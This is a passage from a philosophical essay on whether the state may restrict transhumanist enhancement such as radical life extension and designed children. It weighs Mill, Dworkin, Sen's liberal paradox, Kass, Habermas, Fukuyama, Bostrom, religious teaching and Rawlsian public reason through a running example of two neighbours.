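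The comparison would not persuade Martin. The thief is in the wrong because the purse belongs to someone else, and Martin denies that the length of Helen's life belongs to her. In the same chapter, Mill makes an argument more likely to persuade him. Most Spaniards of Mill's day sincerely thought it a gross impiety to worship God in any way but the Catholic one. If sincere offence were enough to justify a ban, they could rightly ban Protestant services. Martin belongs to a religious minority in a world of people who live for centuries, and some of them surely find his views offensive, so he has as much to fear as Helen from a rule that treats offence as grounds for a ban.

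Mill's principle still leaves open whether Martin's distress is itself a harm, since it makes him sleep badly. Lawyers and philosophers in Britain argued over a similar question after 1957, when an official committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men. Patrick Devlin, a judge, attacked the committee's reasoning in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together as much as its government does, so society may use the criminal law to protect them, as it does to protect the government from treason. He proposed that the law might forbid a practice if ordinary people, of the kind who sit on juries, felt real disgust and indignation at it.

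H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest reply to Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He argued that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when people break their sexual rules in private. If Devlin instead meant that a society is its present morality, then any moral change ends one society and begins another by definition, and nobody need be worse off. Hart also argued that if the law protected people from the suffering of merely knowing that others are doing what they think is wrong, everyone would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. He accepted that the law could restrict offensive conduct in public, where others cannot avoid it.

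On Hart's account, Martin could perhaps object to a clinic advertising outside his church, but not to Helen's age. Devlin's argument might help Martin more, but only if most people share his disgust. If society came to regard early death as barbaric, an ordinary juror might be disgusted by Martin, and Devlin's argument could then be used against him.

Hart's demand for evidence is easier to meet here than in the case he was arguing. Decriminalising private sex left most people's careers, inheritances and pensions unchanged, whereas lifespans of several centuries would alter all of them. Martin could argue that these changes would hurt people, and Mill would have to consider that argument. But it would be an argument about effects, which Martin's distress would not strengthen.

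### Dworkin and Harsanyi on which preferences count

Mill and Hart limit what the law may do. A more radical proposal would leave some preferences out of the calculation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one enjoys or receives oneself, from external ones. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some citizens who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes or think theatre immoral. The swimmers then benefit from both their own preferences and other people's approval of them. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, which conflicts with the idea that each person should count for one and nobody for more than one.

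Suppose that 40 people in Martin's town want public money to go to life extension and 30 want it to go to a concert hall. Another 30 want neither for themselves, but vote for the hall because they think long life is sinful. The hall wins by 60 to 40. If we count only personal preferences, life extension wins by 40 to 30. Dworkin would say that the 40 lost because their neighbours disapprove of how they want to live.

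Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that this isn't double counting, because each of the 100 people voted once. Striking out the 30 moral voters looks more like counting them for less than one. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin had another argument that this reply doesn't refute. In later work he stressed that a procedure meant to treat people as equals would defeat itself if it gave effect to the view that some people deserve less concern than others. This is a good reason to ignore a voter who despises Helen, but less obviously a reason to ignore Martin, who may think Helen matters exactly as much as he does.

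John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977) that social decisions should satisfy people's preferences, corrected for ignorance and careless thinking, but should exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that our moral concern for others rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. In his view, a spiteful man still belongs to the moral community, and only his spiteful preferences are excluded.

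Harsanyi's rule excludes Martin's distress if he merely envies Helen's health, but it counts his wish if he fears for her soul, because he then bears her no ill will. An official would have to decide which motive he has, and Martin might not know himself. The official would also have to determine what Martin would want if he were fully informed, which depends on whether God sets the length of human lives. Harsanyi later favoured Dworkin's broader exclusion of all external preferences, under which no official has to examine Martin's motives or theology.

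### One dose and two people

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that it is not always possible to respect individual choice and also count every preference. The paper starts from the familiar complaint that majority rule is illiberal. Most people agree that a man should be able to paint his own walls pink even if his neighbours would all prefer white. Sen showed that even a small amount of such freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which hardly anyone disputes. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

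Sen's example was about who should read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it works as well with an enhancement drug. Suppose there is a single dose of a drug that permanently sharpens the mind. Martin takes it in option (a), Helen takes it in option (b), and nobody takes it in option (c).

Martin ranks c first, then a, then b. He would prefer that the dose go to waste, but if somebody must take it, he would rather do so himself, because he would keep quiet about it and Helen would use it to win over the whole street. Helen ranks a first, then b, then c. She would love a sharper mind, but she would rather Martin got one, because she is sure it would make him give up his opinions.

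| Options compared | Who should decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Martin takes it (a) or nobody does (c) | Martin, since only his mind is affected | c over a |
| Helen takes it (b) or nobody does (c) | Helen, since only her mind is affected | b over c |
| Martin takes it (a) or Helen does (b) | Both, and they agree | a over b |

So society should prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Whichever option it picks, it ranks another one higher. Econlib describes the same cycle and says the paradox "ties the liberal society in knots".

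Sen proved the general result that no rule can guarantee a best option if it must handle any set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. In the example, the conflict comes entirely from what Martin and Helen want for each other. If each cared only about their own mind, Martin would be indifferent between Helen taking the dose and nobody taking it, and Helen would rank b first. She could then take the dose without either of them objecting.

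### Ways out of the cycle

The solution closest to Dworkin's is to ignore what Martin and Helen want for each other. Helen then takes the dose, and nobody has to take anything against their will. But both would have preferred Martin to take it. A liberal who chooses this solution has to say that an agreement between two people about their own affairs can be disregarded because it rests on what they want for each other.

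Sen later suggested a gentler version, in which people who respect one another's rights may choose not to have some of their preferences counted. If Martin thinks Helen's mind is her business, he can ask society to disregard his preference for a over b. That preference then no longer counts as unanimous, and the cycle disappears. This works only if Martin is liberal enough to make the request, and many people in his position are not.

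They could also make a deal in which Martin takes the dose and Helen gives up her claim to it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes an account of Sen's original example that ends this way, with the prude agreeing to read the book so that his lewd neighbour won't. The quoted writer calls this their joint first preference, but the prude would most prefer that nobody read it, which makes the deal hard to keep. Once Helen has given up her claim, Martin would be happiest pouring the dose down the sink, so somebody would have to watch him swallow it. Enforcing such a deal would be hard to reconcile with Sandberg's view that morphological freedom is inalienable, meaning that it can't be removed from a person without removing part of what makes them a person.

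The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should lose a right when using it would backfire. Martin has a right to choose c over a. But if he uses it, Helen can use hers to choose b over c, leaving him with the option he likes least. Under Gibbard's rule he therefore waives his right, and society chooses a. This removes the cycle, but Martin is enhanced even though he objects to enhancement. He loses his right to refuse because he cares so much about what Helen does.

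Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that rights are a way of ranking options for society. On his view, Martin may refuse the dose and Helen may take it, and after that there is nothing left to rank. This removes the contradiction, but Martin and Helen still end up with the outcome they both like less than *a*. Redefining freedom may not remove even the contradiction. Philip Pettit regards people as free when nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, and List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that this account is also open to a version of Sen's paradox.

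One could simply assume that nobody has preferences like Martin's. But some people do, and how to treat those preferences is the question.

A liberal transhumanist should probably ignore the meddling preferences, even though this sometimes means rejecting an option everyone prefers. The alternatives that keep unanimity end with Martin taking a drug he doesn't want, and few people would call that respecting his choices. Sen's example is contrived, since most opponents would not take an enhancement merely to keep it from someone else. But it shows that a person who wants to protect Martin's refusal can't also promise always to follow preferences that everyone shares.

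### Kind wishes about other people

Other people besides Martin have external preferences. A grandmother wants her grandson to get a treatment, and people who can walk vote for wheelchair ramps. Excluding all such preferences seems to exclude the generous ones as well as the meddling ones.

Dworkin accepted this because the grandson's own wish to be treated already counts. If his grandmother's wish counted too, a boy with twelve fond relatives would have a stronger claim to treatment than an orphan with the same illness. Similarly, wheelchair users should have ramps because they need them and are entitled to them, whether or not other people feel kindly towards wheelchair users.

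This view works less well for people who have no preferences yet. A woman who wants humanity to flourish in 500 years has an external preference, meaning one about other people's lives, and those people can't speak for themselves. A liberal can answer that future people's interests count directly, whether or not she cares about them. But someone who takes a person-affecting view, as Bostrom did in his paper on superintelligence, already leaves out most of those interests. If her wish is excluded too, they don't affect the decision at all.

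Harsanyi's first proposal would keep the generous wishes and drop the hostile ones. But Martin would call his wish for Helen generous, since he believes she is endangering her soul. Excluding it requires saying that he is wrong about what is good for her, a moral and religious judgement that liberals usually hope to avoid.

People who hold this view can't entirely avoid judging their opponents' values. A liberal will defend Martin's right to argue in public that nobody should live for centuries. But she has decided in advance that he can't win unless he shows that long lives harm someone, so she has rejected his claim that how long Helen lives is not up to her. Max More similarly denies that human nature has any claim on our allegiance, while many opponents of transhumanism believe it does. The critic in The New Atlantis who sees morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism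 to its "furthest logical extreme" has a point.

A liberal might reply that society has to follow somebody's view, and that the liberal view takes less from the people who reject it. Martin can live and die as he thinks God intended under that view, while Helen would be dead under Martin's. This reply is strong as long as Helen's choice leaves Martin free to live as he wants.

### Whether enhancement is a private matter

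Dale Carrico, a lecturer at Berkeley who writes on technology and politics, doubts that enhancement can be a private matter. On his blog, Amor Mundi (2008), he complains that More's idea of freedom is "hyper-individualist", in which a lone individual imposes their purposes on their surroundings and disowns their place in a history and a community. Helen would be a curiosity if she alone lived to 240, but if 50 million people did, they would hold the best jobs and own most of the houses, and the pressure on those who refuse might be hard to resist.

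Sandberg writes that people with a right to morphological freedom still need one another and have obligations to one another, though these obligations can never override the right. He expects the technology to get cheaper, but he also expects some people to keep refusing it because they define themselves by not following the crowd. He notes Carrico's claim that real consent requires trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and universal health care, but treats this mainly as the usual disagreement between liberals and social democrats about who should pay for what. That seems fair about the health care, but it doesn't answer the complaint that other people's choices change what Martin can choose.

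A better reply is that many choices we rightly call private have large public effects. When women entered the professions in large numbers, they changed the labour market and family life for everyone, including women who stayed at home. Few people now think the neighbours should have had a vote on each woman's career. If long lives cause problems, a government can often deal with those problems directly without interfering with Helen's body. It could, for instance, limit how long anyone holds a senior post.

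This reply assumes that people can take up a technology one at a time, so it offers little guidance on decisions that can only be made once for everybody, such as whether to launch superintelligence. Morphological freedom gives nobody a right to make that decision on everyone's behalf. Sandberg's principle that nobody may force a person to change suggests that a launch would be wrong if it altered people's bodies without their consent, and the right to life from which he starts counts against risking the lives of people who said no. But if the launch went safely and changed only the world around Martin, his right over his own body would give him no grounds for complaint.

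### Children

Parents also make decisions for their children. Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside what he calls "pre-persons" as a hard case for any theory of rights. But the Declaration of Baily and colleagues includes reproductive technologies among the matters of personal choice, and Hughes, also a transhumanist, wants every parent to have access to genetic technologies that would give their children capacities equal to other children's. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, objects that a complete freedom to modify oneself could endanger future generations. Even if the danger is small, a person's right over their own body doesn't obviously include a right to modify their descendants.

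The usual reply is that no child consents to the genes he is born with, modified or not. Sandberg describes a UNESCO declaration as giving children a right to be born with an unmodified genome, and he thinks this conflicts with its demand that they be given the best possible health. Surgeons already operate on some foetuses, which he thinks changes the future child far more than any genetic modification available when he wrote.

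The reply shows that leaving a child unmodified is also a choice that parents make for him. It doesn't show that every choice is equally acceptable, and we can't use "let each person decide" to work out which ones are, because the child can't be asked, so we need another principle. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future, so parents should preserve important options for them to settle as adults. By this principle, if a life-extending treatment works as well at 20 as in infancy, parents should leave the decision to the child. If it works only on an embryo, parents have to choose, and the principle may favour treatment, because an adult who had been given the capacity for a long life might be able to refuse the care needed to maintain it, while one who hadn't may have no way to get it.

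Martin would find that alarming. Courts commonly let an adult Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion but order one for her young child if the child would otherwise die. If doctors came to see life extension as ordinary medicine, a court might let Martin refuse it for himself but not for his daughter. He could still die at 85, but he might not be able to raise her to expect the same.

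## The view that some changes to human life should be off limits

Mill, Dworkin and Harsanyi treat Martin's opposition to Helen's long life as a fact about Martin, and ask whether that fact should count. Martin would say this doesn't address his claim, which is that people should not live for centuries. He would believe this even if the thought of Helen had never troubled him.

People often say something should be off limits even when everyone directly involved has agreed to it. Nearly every country forbids a healthy man to sell his kidney, however badly he needs the money and the buyer needs the kidney. Even Mill thought nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. Helen's consent alone therefore doesn't defeat Martin's claim, but Martin has to explain why living to 240, or choosing a child's genes, is like selling a kidney.

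### Whether repugnance is evidence

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. The following month Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, testified about human cloning. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), an essay he expanded from that testimony, called for a ban. Kass began with acts that horrify almost everyone, such as eating human flesh, mutilating a corpse, or incest between a father and daughter who both consent. Few people can give an argument that accounts for their horror, but they rarely distrust it for that reason. Kass concluded that repugnance can be "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully put into words. Since many people feel repugnance at the thought of cloning a human being, he argued that we should heed it and stop.

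In testimony that accompanied a later essay, *Preventing a Brave New World*, Kass supported a bill to ban cloning, partly because the ban would give people some control over technologies that threaten to bring about a "post-human" future.

Someone can accept his starting point without wanting any of these bans. A writer at Econlib (2009), who quotes the passage on repugnance, also thinks that moral theories should begin with simple, concrete cases. Most of us are more certain that eating a dead neighbour is wrong than we are of any theory that might explain why.

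But people have felt the same horror at things that were not wrong. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. In 1959 a Virginia judge sentenced Richard and Mildred Loving to a year in prison for marrying, but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state. He later wrote that God had placed the races on separate continents because he did not intend them to mix. Many white Virginians could have described their revulsion in Kass's words, as a knowledge deeper than argument.

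Kass conceded in the same essay that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he added that this is not always for the better. So he needs a way to tell wise feelings from foolish ones.

We can judge revulsion partly by whether it protects the status of the people who feel it and whether it fades with familiarity. Revulsion at interracial marriage protected a social order that favoured the people who felt it, and it weakened as they got to know mixed couples. Horror at cannibalism protects nobody's rank, and nobody suggests that it would fade with familiarity. Unease about test-tube babies did fade. Kass himself opposed in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, and *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom's 2005 reply to the bioconservatives, cites mistaken predictions from that decade that the children would suffer severe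 psychological damage when they learned about their origins.

Nobody has met a 240-year-old woman, so nobody knows which kind of feeling Martin has about her. His feeling is therefore a poor reason for a permanent ban, since a ban would stop us from finding out which kind it is.

### Life as a gift

Kass also offers a reason that doesn't depend on disgust. In a passage that *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* quotes, he writes that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. He says we should respect "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom replies that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and that we are wise to refuse some of them, such as cancer, malaria and dementia. He adds that human nature itself includes a susceptibility to murder, rape and genocide.

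This objection to Kass seems right. If a trait deserves respect merely because nature gave it to us, our susceptibility to malaria deserves respect too. Kass would have to say which of nature's gifts are worth keeping, and for that he would need a standard other than nature.

Michael Sandel's version avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the gifts to be good. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), which he later expanded into a book, he argues that people behave better when they know their talents are not wholly their own doing. Parents learn to accept children they did not choose. Successful people can see that they were lucky, and so have a reason to share with people who weren't. Sandel thinks that if parents could design their children, this knowledge would fade, and humility and solidarity with it. He compares this to insurance. Healthy people share the costs of illness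 because nobody knows who will fall ill next. If everyone could learn their medical future from a genetic test, the healthy would leave the scheme and it would collapse.

Sandel's prediction about solidarity has a gap. A woman whose parents bought her a talent for mathematics did no more to earn it than a woman who got it by chance, so she has the same reason to share what it brings her. She may not see it that way, though. Many heirs to large fortunes seem to feel that they earned them, even though they didn't. So Sandel could be right about what designed people would come to believe, even if their belief would be mistaken.

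He also has to separate enhancement from medicine, which he supports because he thinks it restores natural human capacities. The distinction is easy to draw for a broken leg but much harder for ageing, since a drug that prevented heart disease, cancer and dementia would be medicine by any ordinary standard, and someone who kept taking it might live for a very long time.

Sandel is most persuasive about parents. A father who orders his son's height, temper and memory leaves little room for the son to be someone he didn't expect. Sandel finds the same fault in parents who push their children through constant tutoring and sport. He uses the similarity to criticise the pushing, though a transhumanist would use it to defend designing children. Yet few people want the law to restrain pushy parents. An argument that some parents lack a virtue gives them a reason to behave differently, but it gives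 a legislature much less reason to intervene. It also has little bearing on Helen, who ordered changes only for herself.

### Designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that designing children was a matter of justice as well as of good parenting. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he starts from the premise that people can treat one another as free and equal only if each can see herself as the author of her own life. If parents choose a girl's genes to suit their hopes, they become co-authors of her life. She can later reject what they taught her, but not the genes they chose. Her parents therefore have a power over her that no free person has over an equal, and that she can never undo or have over them in turn. Habermas concludes that society should permit genetic intervention only to prevent serious illness, because parents can safely assume that a child would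 have agreed to that.

The philosopher Hans Jonas had expressed a similar thought more harshly, calling the power of today's planners over later generations "the future bondage of the living to the dead."

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* answers them both. Bostrom replies to Jonas that our descendants will have better technology than we do, so they will be able to make themselves less intelligent and shorter-lived if they prefer. He answers Habermas that a girl with chosen genes has as much choice about her life as she would if she had got the same genes by chance. He adds that she may have more, because health, intelligence and self-control give her more options than they take away. If playing Mozart to pregnant women improved their children's musical talent, he argues, nobody would ban it for fear that a child might one day feel that her parents had programmed her to play the violin.

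This is enough to dismiss the psychological prediction. Habermas says only that we "cannot rule out" harm to the child's sense of freedom, and we can't rule out the same harm from Mozart or piano lessons either.

But Habermas also describes a relation between parent and child, and counting the child's options doesn't tell us whether that relation is fair. Suppose Clara's parents wanted a violinist and paid for her to have a perfect ear and long fingers. She has more options than most girls, but she also knows that playing the violin carries out her parents' plan and that giving it up would waste it. A girl who has the same fingers by luck may disappoint her parents too, but nobody made her to be a violinist. If Clara can't reverse the change herself, it doesn't help her that people in a later century could.

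Even so, the difference from an ordinary upbringing is smaller than Habermas suggests. Clara could not undo learning her native language, or the effect of having started lessons at three. The important difference seems to be how narrow the parents' plan is. An embryo treatment that gave a child a long and healthy life would not determine what she did with it. The argument is therefore strong against making children for particular purposes, but weaker against giving them general advantages. It does not apply to adults who change themselves.

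### Human nature and equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries about adults as well. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he asks what entitles every human being to the same basic rights, given how much people differ in strength, intelligence and looks. He answers that if we set aside all these differences, some essential human quality remains, which he calls "Factor X". He thinks it comes from the way reason, feeling and moral choice combine in human nature, not from any one of them alone. If technology changes that nature in some people and not others, the two groups may no longer share the quality that made them equals. Fukuyama concludes that governments should protect human nature in order to protect equal rights.

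In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom replies mainly by separating two meanings of dignity. One is moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The other is a kind of excellence or worthiness that varies greatly between people. He argues that posthumans, the beings with far greater capacities that we or our descendants might become, could have both. Fukuyama seems to fear that if posthumans gain moral status, someone else must lose it. Bostrom says there is no evidence for such a conservation law. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and the men who had it first did not lose theirs.

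Bostrom has shown that human and posthuman dignity can coexist. Helen's rights don't reduce Martin's, just as a new citizen's vote doesn't abolish anyone else's. Fukuyama's account also has a separate problem. If Factor X is a set of abilities, newborn babies and some severely disabled people lack it. If it is membership of the human species, he hasn't explained why membership matters.

History is less reassuring about whether the two kinds of dignity *would* coexist. Women and black people won equal status largely by insisting that they had the same capacities as the men who already held it. Posthumans would actually have greater capacities, and one of them might ask why a being with ten times Martin's understanding should have only the same rights. Bostrom gives her some encouragement when he suggests that posthumans might reach higher levels of moral excellence than any of us.

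The philosopher Allen Buchanan suggested an answer to her in 2009. On his account, moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons is above it, and being more able doesn't raise their status further, which is why we don't give a brilliant physicist a stronger right to life than her cleaner. This is a better basis for equality than Factor X, and it protects Martin in principle, but it would protect him in practice only if the posthumans accepted it. Fukuyama could still doubt that people with much more power will go on honouring an argument that limits them.

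### Who may change the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), three specialists in health law, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, called for an international treaty to prohibit human cloning and inheritable genetic changes, and to treat them as crimes against humanity. They expected a new species of posthumans to see ordinary people as inferior, and perhaps as fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people might foresee this and attack first. The three therefore considered genocide a predictable risk.

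Bostrom finds a war between modified and unmodified people far-fetched. He points out in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that modified people would probably differ from one another by degrees and overlap with everyone else, so there might not be two distinct camps. The tallest 90 per cent of people could already band together and kill the shortest tenth, but society's laws and institutions prevent it.

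The part about degrees is convincing for most enhancements, but the comparison with height is less convincing because tall people aren't much more powerful than short ones and don't think of themselves as a people. A closer comparison is the European settlers who reached Australia and the Americas with better weapons than the inhabitants had. The laws and institutions there mostly served the settlers.

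Annas, Andrews and Isasi also argue that a change to the species affects all of humanity, and that no scientist, company or single country has the authority to decide for everyone. They conclude that none of these may make such a change on its own, even if it is likely to turn out well. Unlike their first argument, this one doesn't depend on predicting a war.

Taken strictly, this argument would forbid too much. Farming, the printing press and the contraceptive pill all changed the conditions of life for people who had no say. A defender can reply that these spread slowly, and that people could resist them, adapt to them or give them up. But most enhancements would spread in the same way. The argument is strongest where one party can suddenly change everyone's situation and nobody can reverse the change.

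Bostrom partly accepts it there. He says that anyone who intends to create a being capable of taking over the planet would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and that someone programming a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative. He doesn't say who would judge the case, but requiring one is pointless if the programmer can approve it himself.

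Kass and Martin think certain changes are wrong no matter what people decide, but Annas and his co-authors object to people making them without authority. This objection would disappear if humanity could somehow agree to a change.

### What religious teachers say

Bostrom's dignity paper openly sets aside the fear that posthumans might offend a supernatural being. Martin's objection starts from that fear, so he could accept every reply in the paper and remain opposed.

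*Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial intelligence, mentions that some people expect superintelligence and "super-longevity", and that others fear these could eclipse the human person. It also states the Church's view that body and soul are one thing rather than two joined together, since "their union forms a single nature." If that is right, a transhumanist who uploads his mind is mistaken about what he is, because the body he leaves behind is part of him.

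In March 2026 the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, published a fuller judgement. Its *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) describes transhumanism as the expression of "a presumption that is both naive and arrogant." The document starts from the idea that being human is a gift that comes before anything a person does. It holds that human beings know they are finite and long for something that isn't, and that only God can satisfy this longing, through a risen life that people receive and cannot manufacture. On this view, someone who tries to become immortal by technical means is seeking the right thing in the wrong way. According to Aleteia's *Where are you going, humanity?* (2026), the document became one of the main theological foundations of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which appeared in May.

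Leo returned to the subject that November at a university in Peru. Stevenson (2026), in *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life*, quotes him as saying that a limitation is not "a manufacturing defect" but "the very condition of human grandeur". The Pope also warned against confusing scientific progress with "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" while whole peoples are poor and oppressed. The two objections are separate, because cheap treatment for everyone would answer the second but not the first. ZENIT's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) finds a similar mixture in the Commission's text, which objects both to people treating their identity as something to construct and to the new social divisions that an "augmented" humanity would bring.

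Holding this view does not mean opposing medicine. The International Theological Commission says that we must not resign ourselves to all the limitations of life, and praises the potential of human intelligence. But this makes it hard to say where Martin's limit falls. The Commission objects to a quest for immortality, and Helen might say that she only wanted to see her great-grandchildren grow up, and has kept wanting things like that. In Martin's own Bible, Methuselah lives 969 years. Shortly before the Flood, God also declares that man's days shall be 120 years, and readers have long disagreed about whether that was a maximum lifespan or a warning of how much time was left.

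Muslims also have relevant texts that can be read in different ways. In the Qur'an, Satan vows to lead people astray and to command them to alter God's creation. Many jurists have cited the verse against tattoos and cosmetic changes to the body, while allowing treatment that repairs an injury or a defect. Some early commentators thought that "God's creation" here meant the true religion, in which case the verse isn't about bodies. In a well-known saying that is closer to Helen's case, Muhammad is reported to have told believers to seek medical treatment, because God has made a remedy for every disease except old age. A Muslim could take this as a limit on what doctors should attempt, or as a remark about what they can achieve, which would give her no duty to refuse treatment for aging.

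Some believers think their faith supports transhumanism. Latter-day Saints traditionally hold that people can become like God. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which Lincoln Cannon helped found in 2006, counts scientific knowledge and technological power "among the means ordained of God" for doing so in its statement of belief. Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian, went further than most modern transhumanists in thinking that Christians had a duty to use science to resurrect all their ancestors.

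Cannon and Leo XIV agree that people bear God's image and that God wants them to have eternal life. They disagree about whether God wants people to help achieve it through laboratory research. A planner who wants to respect "the religious view" of life extension will therefore have to choose between religious views, which planners in liberal states try hard to avoid doing.

### Reasons for people of other faiths

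The liberal political philosopher John Rawls proposed a rule for this situation in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In a free society, sensible and honest people will always disagree about God and the meaning of life, yet the law binds them all. So when citizens and officials settle basic rights and other fundamental matters, they should rely on reasons that others could reasonably accept whatever their religion. Rawls called this public reason. He later relaxed the rule to let people argue from scripture, provided that they also offer public reasons in due course. He had in mind the opponents of slavery and Martin Luther King, who argued for equality on religious grounds but could also defend it on grounds an atheist could accept.

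Some of the opponents' arguments meet this standard better than others. Danger to ordinary people and the loss of equal rights are clearly public reasons, and so is the Pope's complaint about millionaires. Habermas wrote his argument to pass such a test. Kass's appeal to repugnance mostly fails, since he says himself that nobody can state the reasons behind it. Martin's belief that God sets the length of a life also fails as a basis for law, though he can live by it and preach it. He can also ask that the law let doctors who share it refuse to administer the treatment, much as British law has let doctors refuse to take part in abortions since 1967. Such a conscience clause gives weight to a moral claim without requiring anyone to decide whether it is true.

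Some religious philosophers think the rule is unfair. Nicholas Wolterstorff argued in 1997 that many believers have a religious duty to base their political decisions on their faith, so asking them to set it aside asks more of them than of anyone else. Habermas came to partly agree. He thought officials must give secular reasons, but ordinary citizens may speak in religious terms and unbelievers should help translate what they say. He had already tried such a translation in a 2001 speech. In Genesis, God makes human beings and is not one of them. Habermas suggested that even an unbeliever can find meaning in this. In his view, people can owe their existence to a creator and still be equal among themselves, but they could not be equal if some of them had designed the others.

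That translation works well, but it changes Martin's argument. His claim was about God, and the secular version would permit Helen's treatment, so a believer may reasonably feel that it is no longer his argument.

### Transhumanism under the same test

If Martin has to offer reasons that Helen can accept, she has to do the same for him. This is easy when she only wants permission, because "It's my body, and I would like to stay alive" doesn't depend on a theory of human destiny. Health is a public reason too, so a government could pay for treatments that prevent dementia without taking a view on whether people should become posthuman.

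Some transhumanists hold that humanity should keep surpassing itself, and that beings greater than we are would be better. In a chapter on the website of The New Atlantis (2008), the political scientist Charles Rubin argues that transhumanists place human dignity in our capacity to keep overcoming what we are. Yet many of them also say that posthumans would exceed us as far as we exceed bacteria, which would make the posthuman world incomprehensible to us. In that case, nobody alive can judge whether it would be good. Rubin calls the hope for it "nothing more than a leap of faith."

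This criticism is serious for public reason because Martin can't weigh a good that its own advocates say no living person could understand. He might fairly ask why their faith should count for more than his. But the criticism applies only to the remote future. People today can understand what another healthy decade would offer and why Helen wants one.

Rubin also charges transhumanists with contempt for people as they are, and calls their outlook "cattle-prod humanitarianism". As an example, he quotes Bostrom's list of the ugly things in human nature. The list does leave out kindness and courage, which are as much a part of human nature as murder is. Still, somebody who wants to cure a friend's illness doesn't despise the friend, and Bostrom insists that human and posthuman dignity are compatible. Rubin's prediction that enhanced people would pity and condescend to the unimproved is more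 plausible, and Martin would dislike being treated that way.

His remaining objection is that transhumanists value free choice but believe the brain is a machine, so the choices they praise may not be free and the self making them may not exist. This proves little against transhumanism in particular, because many people who are not transhumanists also think the brain is a physical thing and still rely on the idea of free choice when they vote, marry and sign contracts.

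In *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021), the philosopher Susan Levin argues that transhumanists value reason far above everything else in the mind and treat the mind as a set of separate parts, as if an engineer could increase memory or intelligence and reduce unwelcome emotions without changing the rest. She thinks neuroscience provides evidence against this view, because thinking and feeling depend on each other throughout. She also doubts the movement's commitment to individual choice, since some advocates of enhancement have argued that moral improvements to people's brains should be compulsory.

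People of any religion can check Levin's point about the brain, and it should worry anyone who plans to redesign human character. It is less troubling for life extension, which aims to keep the body working and does not try to redesign character. It would not justify a ban on changes to the mind if careful trials could show which ones were safe. Liberal transhumanists such as Sandberg can agree with Levin about compulsion.

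Launching superintelligence is harder to justify to Martin than Helen's treatment, because a launch would change his world as well as hers. One possible defense is that it might prevent many deaths. Martin would understand that reason, since he also thinks it is bad when people die young, though he might not agree that it justifies the risk. Another is that greater minds than ours ought to exist and that humanity's purpose is to produce them. This second defense is as much a doctrine about the meaning of life as anything Martin hears in church, and he has the same right to refuse to be governed by it as anyone has to refuse to be governed by a religion.

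## The view that the future should be divided between ways of life

Helen doesn't want to die at 85 to satisfy Martin, who doesn't want to live in a society built around her hopes. If there is enough room and wealth, perhaps neither has to. Each side could have a territory, or a share of what humanity owns, and use it as it thinks right. People who favour this look for a settlement that both sides would prefer to a contest over who decides for everyone. They can do so without deciding whether God sets the length of a human life.

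### Separate communities

At the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick listed many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought not, and concluded that the best world would be a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked, try to attract members, and leave when they wanted, but could not impose their community on anyone else.

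Communities inside the framework can be as strict as their members wish. One might hold all property in common, and another might forbid its residents to take life-extending drugs. In a town where everybody has agreed to refuse the drugs, Martin would grow old among people who were also growing old, which morphological freedom did not offer him. The town might also suit Ruth, who wants to live in a society she understands.

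Nozick first imagined a world that anyone could leave for another of their own design. Such a world would last only if nobody in it could think of one they preferred. He admitted that real communities, unlike these imagined worlds, can invade their neighbours, keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, or stop them from leaving. He therefore wanted a central authority to prevent invasions and settle disputes that communities couldn't settle themselves, though he did not work out what form it should take or how to control it. He also thought that children must somehow learn what other communities exist, but saw that their parents might have moved away to keep them from finding out.

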